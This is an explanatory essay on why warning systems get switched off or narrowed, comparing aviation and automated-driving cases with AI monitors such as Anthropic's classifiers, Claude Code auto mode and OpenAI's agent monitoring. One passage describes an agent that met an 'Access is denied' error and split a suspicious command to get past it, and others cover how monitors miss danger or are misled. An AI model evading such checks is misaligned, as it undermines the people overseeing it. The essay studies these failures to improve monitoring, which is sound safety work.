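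FAA staff and NTSB investigators simulated the approach with the warning's original settings and found that the warning would have sounded 64 seconds before impact. The radar controller was on a call to another centre then, but the call ended eight seconds later, and the recordings show no other activity from him for the next 35 seconds. To pass the warning on, he would have had to telephone the control tower, which was by then in radio contact with the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough for the message to reach the pilots and for them to climb.

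Two other warnings did work that night. The controllers' en-route radar had its own low-altitude alert, which made no sound and used a single height for the whole approach. It appeared about six seconds before impact. The ground proximity warning in the cockpit also sounded, but the captain failed to react. In 1995 an FAA manager could have named both systems as backups. Listing them was not enough, because someone also had to work out how many seconds of warning each would give on an approach like this one.

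The NTSB's conclusion depends on the controller acting on the alert. The simulation used the settings that had produced so many nuisance warnings, and a controller who had heard them for years might have been slow to pick up the telephone. The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash with adjusted settings, which still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, controllers would have heard about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash.

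Even so, narrowing the warning this far looks like a mistake. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each nuisance alarm costs $5 and a crash costs $500 million. The 16,000 alarms would have cost $80,000, so the warning was worth keeping if controllers would have acted in time on at least one in 6,000 alerts that preceded a crash.

That calculation relies on hindsight, because Guam is where the crash happened. A fairer one spreads one crash over all 193 sites that had the warning. If every site had 18 nuisance alarms a day for two and a half years, the alarms would cost about $16 million in total, and controllers would need to act in time on only about 3% of true alerts to justify that cost.

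The NTSB listed the FAA's inhibition of the warning among the factors that contributed to the accident. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a summary of the accident, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns". But the FAA could have adjusted the settings at Guam instead of either keeping a noisy warning or inhibiting almost all of it. It did so in under three weeks once the warning had become urgent, and the new settings kept the warning where aircraft descend towards hills.

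After the crash, the FAA checked the warning elsewhere. According to the NTSB chronology, test flights at 23 sites revealed an inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, that the FAA hadn't known about. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. Aspen and Palm Springs had so many low-altitude alarms that the FAA sent help to reduce them. The FAA also began to develop central oversight of changes to such software. Until then, a local facility and a regional office had been able to remove nearly all of a safety warning, and later evaluators could overlook the removal.

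### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the three ways Uber had limited the car's emergency braking. Only one of the stated reasons was explicitly about false alarms.

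| What Uber did | Kind of change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving | Disabling | The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands |
| Made its own system wait one second before emergency braking | Retuning | False alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres |
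| Ruled out hard braking when it could only soften a crash, not prevent it | Narrowing | Perhaps the general aim of avoiding erratic behaviour |

The last reason is the least clear. According to the preliminary report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018), emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That explanation could cover both the delay and not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable. It doesn't mention false alarms, although braking hard for no reason would be erratic behaviour.

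Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classed her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the class changed it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second delay then began, during which it didn't alert the supervising employee. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

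Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. When the delay began, preventing the collision already required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the ban on hard braking in unavoidable crashes would still have applied. Lifting that ban as well would have helped somewhat, but Uber let braking build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit at 31 to 35 mph if it had used the full 1.2 seconds, or at about 22 to 24 mph with the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash.

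Volvo's disabled system might have prevented the death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that, with automatic braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, tested the same model of car on a track with a moving dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

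Uber had turned off one safeguard and restricted another, and it relied on the employee to replace them. It had also weakened this human supervision a few months earlier by reducing the crew of each test car from two people to one. The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times during the last three minutes. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, a form of misuse in which people stop watching a system that usually works.

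The NTSB was less critical of the delay on its own. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the delay with a ban on hard braking in unavoidable crashes, and to removing Volvo's system without fully replacing it. Uber's automated driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager when it made these choices, and the other road users who bore much of the risk had no say in them.

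After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command takes priority, so both systems could run together. It shortened the one-second delay in steps, testing the effect, and then removed it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But by then its cars were limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, down from 45 mph before the crash, so the result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

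### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic started with a monitor that it knew was too sensitive. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, classifiers screened requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and the software passed any flagged request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

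Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries because the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic expected the false alarms to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company improved the classifier. The classifier's sensitive threshold also served a commercial purpose, since it let Anthropic sell the model for other work in the meantime.

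Complaints about over-blocking predated Fable 5. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes more than 30 reports from April 2026 that an earlier model's classifier flagged seemingly harmless content, including ordinary software development. When Fable 5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

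On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier. Staff had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the rules for what to block with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and produced new training data to match. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now get answers about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

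The broad version had been in public use for less than six weeks. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June because of US export controls and restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

On detection, the August announcement says only that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no hit rate for either version and doesn't say how many harmful requests the company tested. The 85% figure can't fill that gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150 of the same requests:

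| | Requests flagged | Dangerous requests caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| New classifier, no loss of detection | 150 | 10 | 6.7% |
| New classifier, most detection lost | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |

Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases. When dangerous requests are rare, the total number of flags is almost useless for estimating how many of those requests the classifier catches.

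Anthropic describes two changes that would affect detection differently. It says the classifier now distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones more accurately, which can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. It also says it moved the boundary so that fewer very-likely-harmless requests fall inside the safety margin. On its own, moving the boundary means missing any dangerous requests that were disguised well enough to fall in that margin, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

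One reason not to publish the miss rate is that it could help attackers. If an attacker knew that 2% of dangerous requests get through, they could expect to succeed after about 50 varied attempts, assuming each had the same independent chance. But Anthropic did publish a 17% miss rate for auto mode in Claude Code. Unless it publishes a comparable figure for biology or shows one to an outside body, nobody outside the company can tell whether the retraining weakened protection.

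A Fable 5 user can't switch this monitor off, whereas a Claude Code user can switch off permission prompts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a setting that stops the automatic change of model, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so a stranger's web page can trigger a block. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier stops before any answer appears, so users also pay when it stops a harmless question by mistake.

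The fallback also makes each false alarm less disruptive, because the user normally still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic can therefore tolerate more false alarms than it could if every block ended in a refusal.

Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but nobody reports the dangerous requests that get through. The FAA had the same problem at Guam, where controllers heard every nuisance alarm but could not notice a missing alert until an aircraft crashed. An organisation that adjusts a monitor in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it less sensitive, unless it also deliberately tests whether the monitor catches real dangers.

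### Blocks that users could not see

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5's 319-page safety document disclosed a safeguard against using the model for cutting-edge AI development. If Fable 5 detected such a request, it would answer less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

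Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

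Anthropic didn't estimate that increase or explain why visibility should cause one. One plausible reason is that an evader who sees a block learns which wording failed and can try another, so the classifier has to cover a wider range of wordings.

A hidden block can't produce a cry-wolf effect in the usual sense, because the user never hears an alarm, but it can damage trust more. A developer who gets a poor answer from a model with hidden limits can't tell an ordinary mistake from a deliberate one, and so has reason to doubt the good answers too. Wrong blocks also go unreported if nobody knows they happened. Letting users find and contest the errors meant more false alarms, but that was probably worthwhile for a measure that affected three requests in 10,000.

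### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents and sends the alerts to people other than the employee whose agent caused them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as of March 2026. Within 30 minutes of the end of each session, a model reads the record, including the agent's reasoning and every command it ran, and grades anything suspicious by severity. Specialist safety and security teams then investigate.

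In five months the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which is about seven a day, or at most one for every 20,000 sessions. Many of these came from tests in which OpenAI staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. It raised no alerts of the highest severity in real use. The controllers at Guam, who were also separating aircraft, had 18 nuisance alarms a day even after the FAA had adjusted the settings.

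A false alarm here takes up an investigator's time but doesn't delay the programmer, who therefore has no reason to look for a way around the monitor. The investigators could still tire of false alarms, but dealing with alerts is their job, and seven a day leaves time to read each one properly.

Some of the alerts also led OpenAI to fix their cause. In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways to get past it, splitting up a suspicious command so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent, so alerts fell with no loss of detection.

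OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how many incidents the monitor misses in real use. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own, but those were probably easier to spot. Tarre doesn't say how many of the 1,000 alerts were correct. A low number of alerts could mean that the agents mostly behave well or that the threshold is too high.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disabled its monitor in these cases. Uber came closer in 2018, when concern about false alarms led it to suppress an automated system's emergency braking, though only for a second at a time.

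OpenAI's arrangement works partly because the monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them, so it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The company hopes that faster reviews could eventually check actions beforehand, which would prevent harm that the present system can only report. This would also shift the burden of false alarms from the investigators to the programmers. If such a monitor wrongly stopped one session in 1,000, then at a rate of 20 million sessions over five months it would cause about 130 false blocks a day, and the employees whose work had stopped would start complaining to OpenAI.

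## What keeps a warning system switched on

People switch warnings off for different reasons, so no single remedy works for every case. Alaskan pilots who heard "pull up" over safe ground needed fewer such alerts. A pilot who silences an alert for a good reason and then forgets to turn it back on needs a switch that resets automatically. After the crashes at Ketchikan and Togiak, the NTSB asked the FAA for both changes and for written procedures.

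### Fewer useless warnings

After the Ketchikan crash, the NTSB issued recommendation A-17-35, which asked the FAA to reduce nuisance alerts for single-engine aircraft that often fly below the alerting height, while keeping TAWS protection effective. The NTSB (2018) repeated the recommendation after flight 3153.

The FAA's main response was to allow less sensitive equipment. Flight 3153 carried Class B TAWS, which alerted within 700 feet of the ground. Class C, for smaller aircraft, allows as little as 200 feet of clearance in cruise before alerting. In 2020 the FAA let nine Alaskan airlines use Class C on visual flights if it included a terrain display, according to Aviation Week. A newer standard also lowered the Class B alert height to 500 feet, though a pilot cruising at 500 feet could still set off alerts.

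Class C equipment gives fewer alerts than Class B, but the reduction depends on the terrain. RTCA, a US organisation that develops standards for aircraft equipment, asked a committee of manufacturers, airlines and officials to study the problem. The committee watched a simulated replay of the Ketchikan flight in which Class B equipment gave 200 alerts and Class C gave 160 (RTCA, *Meeting Minutes, Meeting of Special Committee 231*, 2019). A smaller clearance reduces alerts over flat or rolling ground, but in a valley the system also detects the higher slopes around the aircraft, so a pilot who follows the valley safely still hears alerts.

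Pilots may keep inhibiting alerts out of habit even if nuisance alerts become less common. The Cessna that crashed near Juneau in 2015 already had the less sensitive class of equipment. Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell, who co-chaired the committee, said nothing earlier in that flight would have caused a nuisance alert, so the pilot had no need to inhibit the system.

The committee met Alaskan operators in Anchorage that December. RTCA's *Meeting Minutes, Meeting of Special Committee 231* (2019) records one favoured idea from that session, a switch that selects Class B for instrument flight and Class C for visual flight. A pilot who flew into cloud with the switch on Class C would get warnings later than on Class B, but would still get some.

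Anthropic has made a similar change to auto mode's classifier. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier now receives the current state of the project, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted (Anthropic). The same command can be harmless in one situation and destructive in another, so this information can prevent false alarms without a higher threshold.

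A second, slower check can also remove false alarms, as it does in auto mode, though there it also leads to more misses. NASA and the FAA have worked on a comparable system for terrain warnings, which calculates escape paths to the left, to the right and straight ahead, and gives no warning as long as one of them is clear. This would remove many alerts in valleys, but the warning comes only when few options remain, and the system needs data on how well the aircraft can climb. A cheap version without data on weight and temperature would have to assume a poor climb, which would bring back some nuisance alerts.

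In 2020, the committee chose this technology, as a display for tablets and phones, because developers could build it fairly quickly, it raised no regulatory issues, and its use would be voluntary (RTCA, 2020). Pilots who already have more information than they want may not use a voluntary display. One participant in Anchorage said that some Caravan operators had declined traffic displays because they found them distracting.

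### Warnings that show how likely the danger is

A likelihood alarm has several levels, each for a different probability that the danger is real. Robert Sorkin, who asked in 1988 why people were turning off alarms, tested this design the same year with Kantowitz and Kantowitz in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers indicated a signal, and an automated monitor showed them the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily add to the demands on their attention.

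Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with ordinary two-state ones in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more and did better at both tasks. When people could check the underlying data, they did worse at their other task with the two-state alarm but not with the graded one.

A small calculation shows why grading can help. Take 100 alarms, of which 20 are true, and an operator who answers each kind of alarm as often as it is true. The numbers are invented:

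| Alarm | Number | True | True alarms answered | False alarms answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 100 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Two levels: danger likely | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Two levels: danger possible | 80 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

With two alarm levels, the operator answers 13 true alarms instead of four, and seven false ones instead of 16. But the operator answers almost none of the four true alarms at the lower level. A designer who splits an alarm into levels should therefore expect people to neglect the lower one, and should assign a danger to it only if missing that danger is tolerable.

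Dividing alerts into levels has not always worked. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, pilots with an alert prone to false alarms still responded about a second late even when the alert had three levels. TAWS has always separated cautions from warnings, but Alaskan pilots inhibited both. RTCA's committee considered silencing only the cautions, but a warning would still have sounded whenever a pilot landed on a frozen lake that was missing from the database.

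The lower warning level also has to be informative. Suppose Claude Code showed an amber light for actions that only the first stage flags and a red light for those that both stages flag. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one red light in six would mark a dangerous action, but only one amber light in 780 would, which is hardly better than picking actions at random.

Designers can also try to get people to respond again to an alarm they have stopped believing. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) tested two methods in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect* and found that response rates can recover. But a higher response rate is an improvement only if the extra responses are worth making. If one alarm in ten is true and people can't tell which, they will make an average of nine needless responses for each additional true alarm they answer.

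Responding needlessly to a warning can be fatal in an aircraft. *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* (Head, 2023) describes a 2013 crash in which the pilot of an air ambulance helicopter climbed into cloud and lost control. The NTSB concluded that he was probably responding to an obstacle alert.

### An inhibit switch that resets

Recommendation A-18-15 called for the FAA to change the TAWS standard so that alerts do not stay inhibited indefinitely if the pilot forgets to restore them. In 2019, an NTSB investigator told RTCA's committee about Alaskan operations in which the alerts were off for 9,000 of 11,000 flight hours (82%). Pilots often inhibited the alerts before takeoff, so forgetting to restore them was only part of the problem.

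That figure is a rough guide to how often crews inhibited the alerts on flights that landed safely, which the crash records leave out. But it covers all flight hours, whereas the crashes happened close to high ground.

The simplest remedy is a mechanical switch with a timer, which an airline could fit without new TAWS software. An engineer from Universal Avionics, another manufacturer, objected that pilots would just press it again every ten minutes.

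A timer might have restored the alerts in time on Flight 3153. The crew flew low until about four minutes before impact, and the simulated caution came 46 seconds before impact. A timer that expired in the little over three minutes between would have turned the alerts back on in time. If the crew had kept pressing a ten-minute switch while flying low, with the last press at a random point in the final ten minutes of low flight, the alerts would have been back on for the caution in about a third of cases. On the same assumption, a five-minute switch would have worked in about two-thirds of cases but required twice as many presses.

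A switch could instead restore the alerts once the terrain that caused them is no longer a threat. On Honeywell's assumed path, the alerts seem to have paused during the climb, so this kind of switch would probably have restored them before the caution. But in mountains one threat follows another, and the pilot would have to keep inhibiting new alerts. An Alaskan operator who liked the idea of a timed switch told the committee that it would not work for pilots who inhibit the alerts every day unless the alerts also became less frequent.

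Resetting only when the aircraft powers up would not be enough. At the meeting described in RTCA's *SC-231 Plenary #18* (2024), Richard Adler of the FAA pointed out that in some of the accidents the pilot had inhibited the alerts at the start of the same flight. He called the issue a "hot topic" at the FAA and said that if RTCA did not add an automatic reset to its standard, the FAA would probably require one in its own.

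RTCA's committee did not add it. According to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Summary* (2025), the committee reported in June 2025 that this was not the time to change the standard. Under RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2025) from that September, the committee will reconsider when the FAA settles its plans for ground collision avoidance, or in June 2028, ten years after the recommendation.

The delay occurs because many operators installed their equipment years ago, and new software can cost more than they are willing to pay. Providers of AI agents, by contrast, can change a setting for every user in one update. They could end bypass mode when an agent leaves the project folder or connects to a live database, much like a switch that resets when the terrain changes.

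### Procedures for inhibiting and restoring

Until the equipment changes, pilots have to remember to restore the alerts. In Recommendation A-18-14, the NTSB asked the FAA to work with airlines that fly low in mountains on procedures for when to test, inhibit and restore the alerts. It also asked the FAA to make pilots and managers aware of the risks of distraction from constant alerts and complacency from routinely inhibiting them.

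In 2021 the FAA told the NTSB that it was finishing a safety alert on the subject and planned to publish it in mid-2022. According to Head, that alert never appeared. Instead, in March 2023 the FAA issued InFO 23003, a notice of less than two pages. In it, the FAA asks airlines to check that their training programmes adequately cover the inhibit switch, but the notice isn't binding and includes no model procedure.

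Head suggests that the FAA may have left out a model procedure because nobody agrees on the best way to use TAWS on low-altitude visual flights. The operators in Anchorage had at least one candidate, in which a pilot who routinely takes off with the alerts inhibited restores them on climbing through a particular altitude. This costs nothing and gives the pilot a cue, but the pilot gets no cue if the flight stays low, as flight 3153 did for 20 minutes.

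The GPS spoofing workgroup also tells crews what to check before they restore the alerts. An organisation that lets programmers bypass permission prompts could similarly specify which work bypass mode is acceptable for and which event ends it.

### Making each false alarm cheaper

A provider or an airline that cannot prevent false alarms can sometimes reduce the problems they cause. Some Alaskan pilots inhibited TAWS because the alerts upset their passengers. When the FAA learned of this, it had operators tell passengers before take-off that they might hear alerts and that this was not unusual. The briefing removes one reason for inhibiting the alerts without changing the alerts themselves.

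RTCA's committee also considered sounding each terrain alert once instead of repeating it. One operator said that in an area called Donlin Creek, an alert may sound continuously for ten minutes. A single alert would be much easier to tolerate, but a busy crew could miss it and couldn't hear when the danger had passed.

Automatic reviewers of AI agents make false alarms less disruptive by sending them to the agent instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI, Auto-review examined 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three (Trębacz and colleagues). Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

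Claude Code's auto mode does the same until the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then returns to manual approval, or ends the process if no user is there to ask. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would get about 20 false blocks in 5,000 harmless actions that reach the classifier, so a long session can reach the 20-block limit without any dangerous action. If the errors were independent, three false blocks in a row would happen only about once in 16 million actions. They are not independent, because an agent that retries a wrongly blocked task is likely to be wrongly blocked again.

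A reviewer of this kind must also be hard to manipulate, whether by the agent or by outsiders. OpenAI gives the review to a separate agent because the main agent has an incentive to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Anthropic's classifier does not see the web pages and files that the agent reads, which makes it harder for outsiders to get an action approved by planting text there. It should also be harder for them to trigger false alarms, since planted text can affect the classifier only by changing what the agent tries to do.

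A separate program scans the web pages and files for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it warns the agent without interrupting the user (Anthropic). Aircraft receiving spoofed satellite signals have no comparable filter, so a false position can go directly into the terrain calculation and trigger a warning that the crew hears.

### The risk of relying on silence

People have little reason to turn off a monitor that seldom interrupts them, but they can also come to rely on its silence and stop supervising, which is misuse.

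Users can't learn from experience how far to trust that silence. If all seven of Auto-review's denials were correct and it catches 90.3% of dangerous actions, as it did in OpenAI's synthetic tests of overeager agents, it would also approve one dangerous action in roughly every 13,000 actions. Over those 13,000 actions, the user would be asked to step in about four times. A user might work for weeks before one of these approvals did visible damage, and until then the lack of interruptions would make the monitor seem reliable.

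The monitor may also fail to warn in cases where a person would object. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user's instructions as consent to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. A user who was watching could have corrected this immediately.

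Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

The supervising employee in Uber's test car had a similar problem, because the system usually drove well enough that watching the road seemed unnecessary. Telling people to stay alert is a weak remedy. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but someone whose agent has run for hours without interruption may not notice when it is about to make one. A setting that always requires approval for such changes would be safer than relying on the user to remember, and users should find it easier to read a few prompts about serious actions carefully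 than hundreds about routine ones.

Providers can also have people review a random sample of approved actions. Reviewers would find more misses if they concentrated on actions that the first stage flagged and the second cleared, because few actions in ordinary traffic would be dangerous. Reviewing takes staff time but doesn't interrupt users.

### Who controls the switch

Most users keep a product's default setting, so the default can matter more than the options. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt to switch. The change therefore affects people who never chose a setting more than those who chose bypass mode.

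Anthropic also limits the effect of users' earlier choices. Auto mode suspends their broadest exemptions, such as one for every Python command, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To carry out one of these, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Administrators can add to this list, choose the default for their organisation or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a US company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Central control prevents a tired programmer from removing a safeguard that protects everyone. It also puts the decision further from the people who deal with the false alarms. If an administrator leaves them no reasonable way to work, they may move to a tool the company doesn't monitor.

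A record of who turned each monitor off, for what work, and when it is due to come back on would help with both problems. At Guam, staff reportedly meant to inhibit the altitude warning only temporarily, but nobody had to renew or justify the change, and it lasted until the crash. With an expiry date, someone would have had to decide again whether to keep the warning off.

Small aircraft often don't record even basic flight data. The NTSB has asked the FAA to require charter and commuter airlines to install flight data recorders and to review the data for deviations from normal procedure. An airline that did this could see how often its pilots inhibit terrain alerts, and for how long, without waiting for an accident or relying on pilots to report themselves.

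### Measures that reveal disuse early

Providers and airlines can detect disuse before an accident by measuring how operators respond to warnings as well as how accurate the warnings are. OpenAI tracks how often users override Auto-review, how long its reviews take and which commands it flags most often. Each of the following measures can indicate a problem, but each also has an innocent explanation that needs to be ruled out.

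| Measure | Sign of disuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: the share of blocks that users reverse | It rises over time | The blocks really are wrong |
| Time to approve a prompt | It falls to a second or two, even for unusual requests | The requests are short and familiar |
| Share of sessions in bypass mode | It rises, especially on live systems | More work takes place in isolated copies |
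| Inhibitions never reversed | Alerts or prompts stay off after the work that justified it | The exemption covers only a harmless action |
| Refusals of planted dangerous requests | They become less frequent as prompts accumulate | People recognise the requests as tests |

A high override rate may reflect good judgement by users. If five in six blocks are wrong, users who reverse most of them are mainly correcting the monitor's mistakes. Reviewers can tell good judgement from bad by checking a sample of overrides and counting how many of the reversed blocks were right.

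The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode is a direct test of Anthropic's new default. Before the change, it was a quarter. If users were mainly avoiding interruptions, the share should fall now that auto mode interrupts them less. If it doesn't, the users still in bypass mode probably have another reason, such as speed, habit or an isolated environment.

Surveys can show why pilots switch off warnings, which settings and logs don't record. The NBAA (2026) is asking pilots how they respond to terrain alerts and plans to use the answers to advise manufacturers. Like Hageland's self-reports, a survey misses alerts that pilots forgot they had inhibited, so surveys work best alongside recorded data.

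Counting only the warnings that are switched off can also miss disuse. Some aircraft have a separate warning that sounds when the aircraft descends below a height the pilot sets. The NTSB investigator on RTCA's committee said that in the crashes he had investigated, this height was typically set to zero. At that setting, the warning is on but cannot sound before the aircraft reaches the ground.
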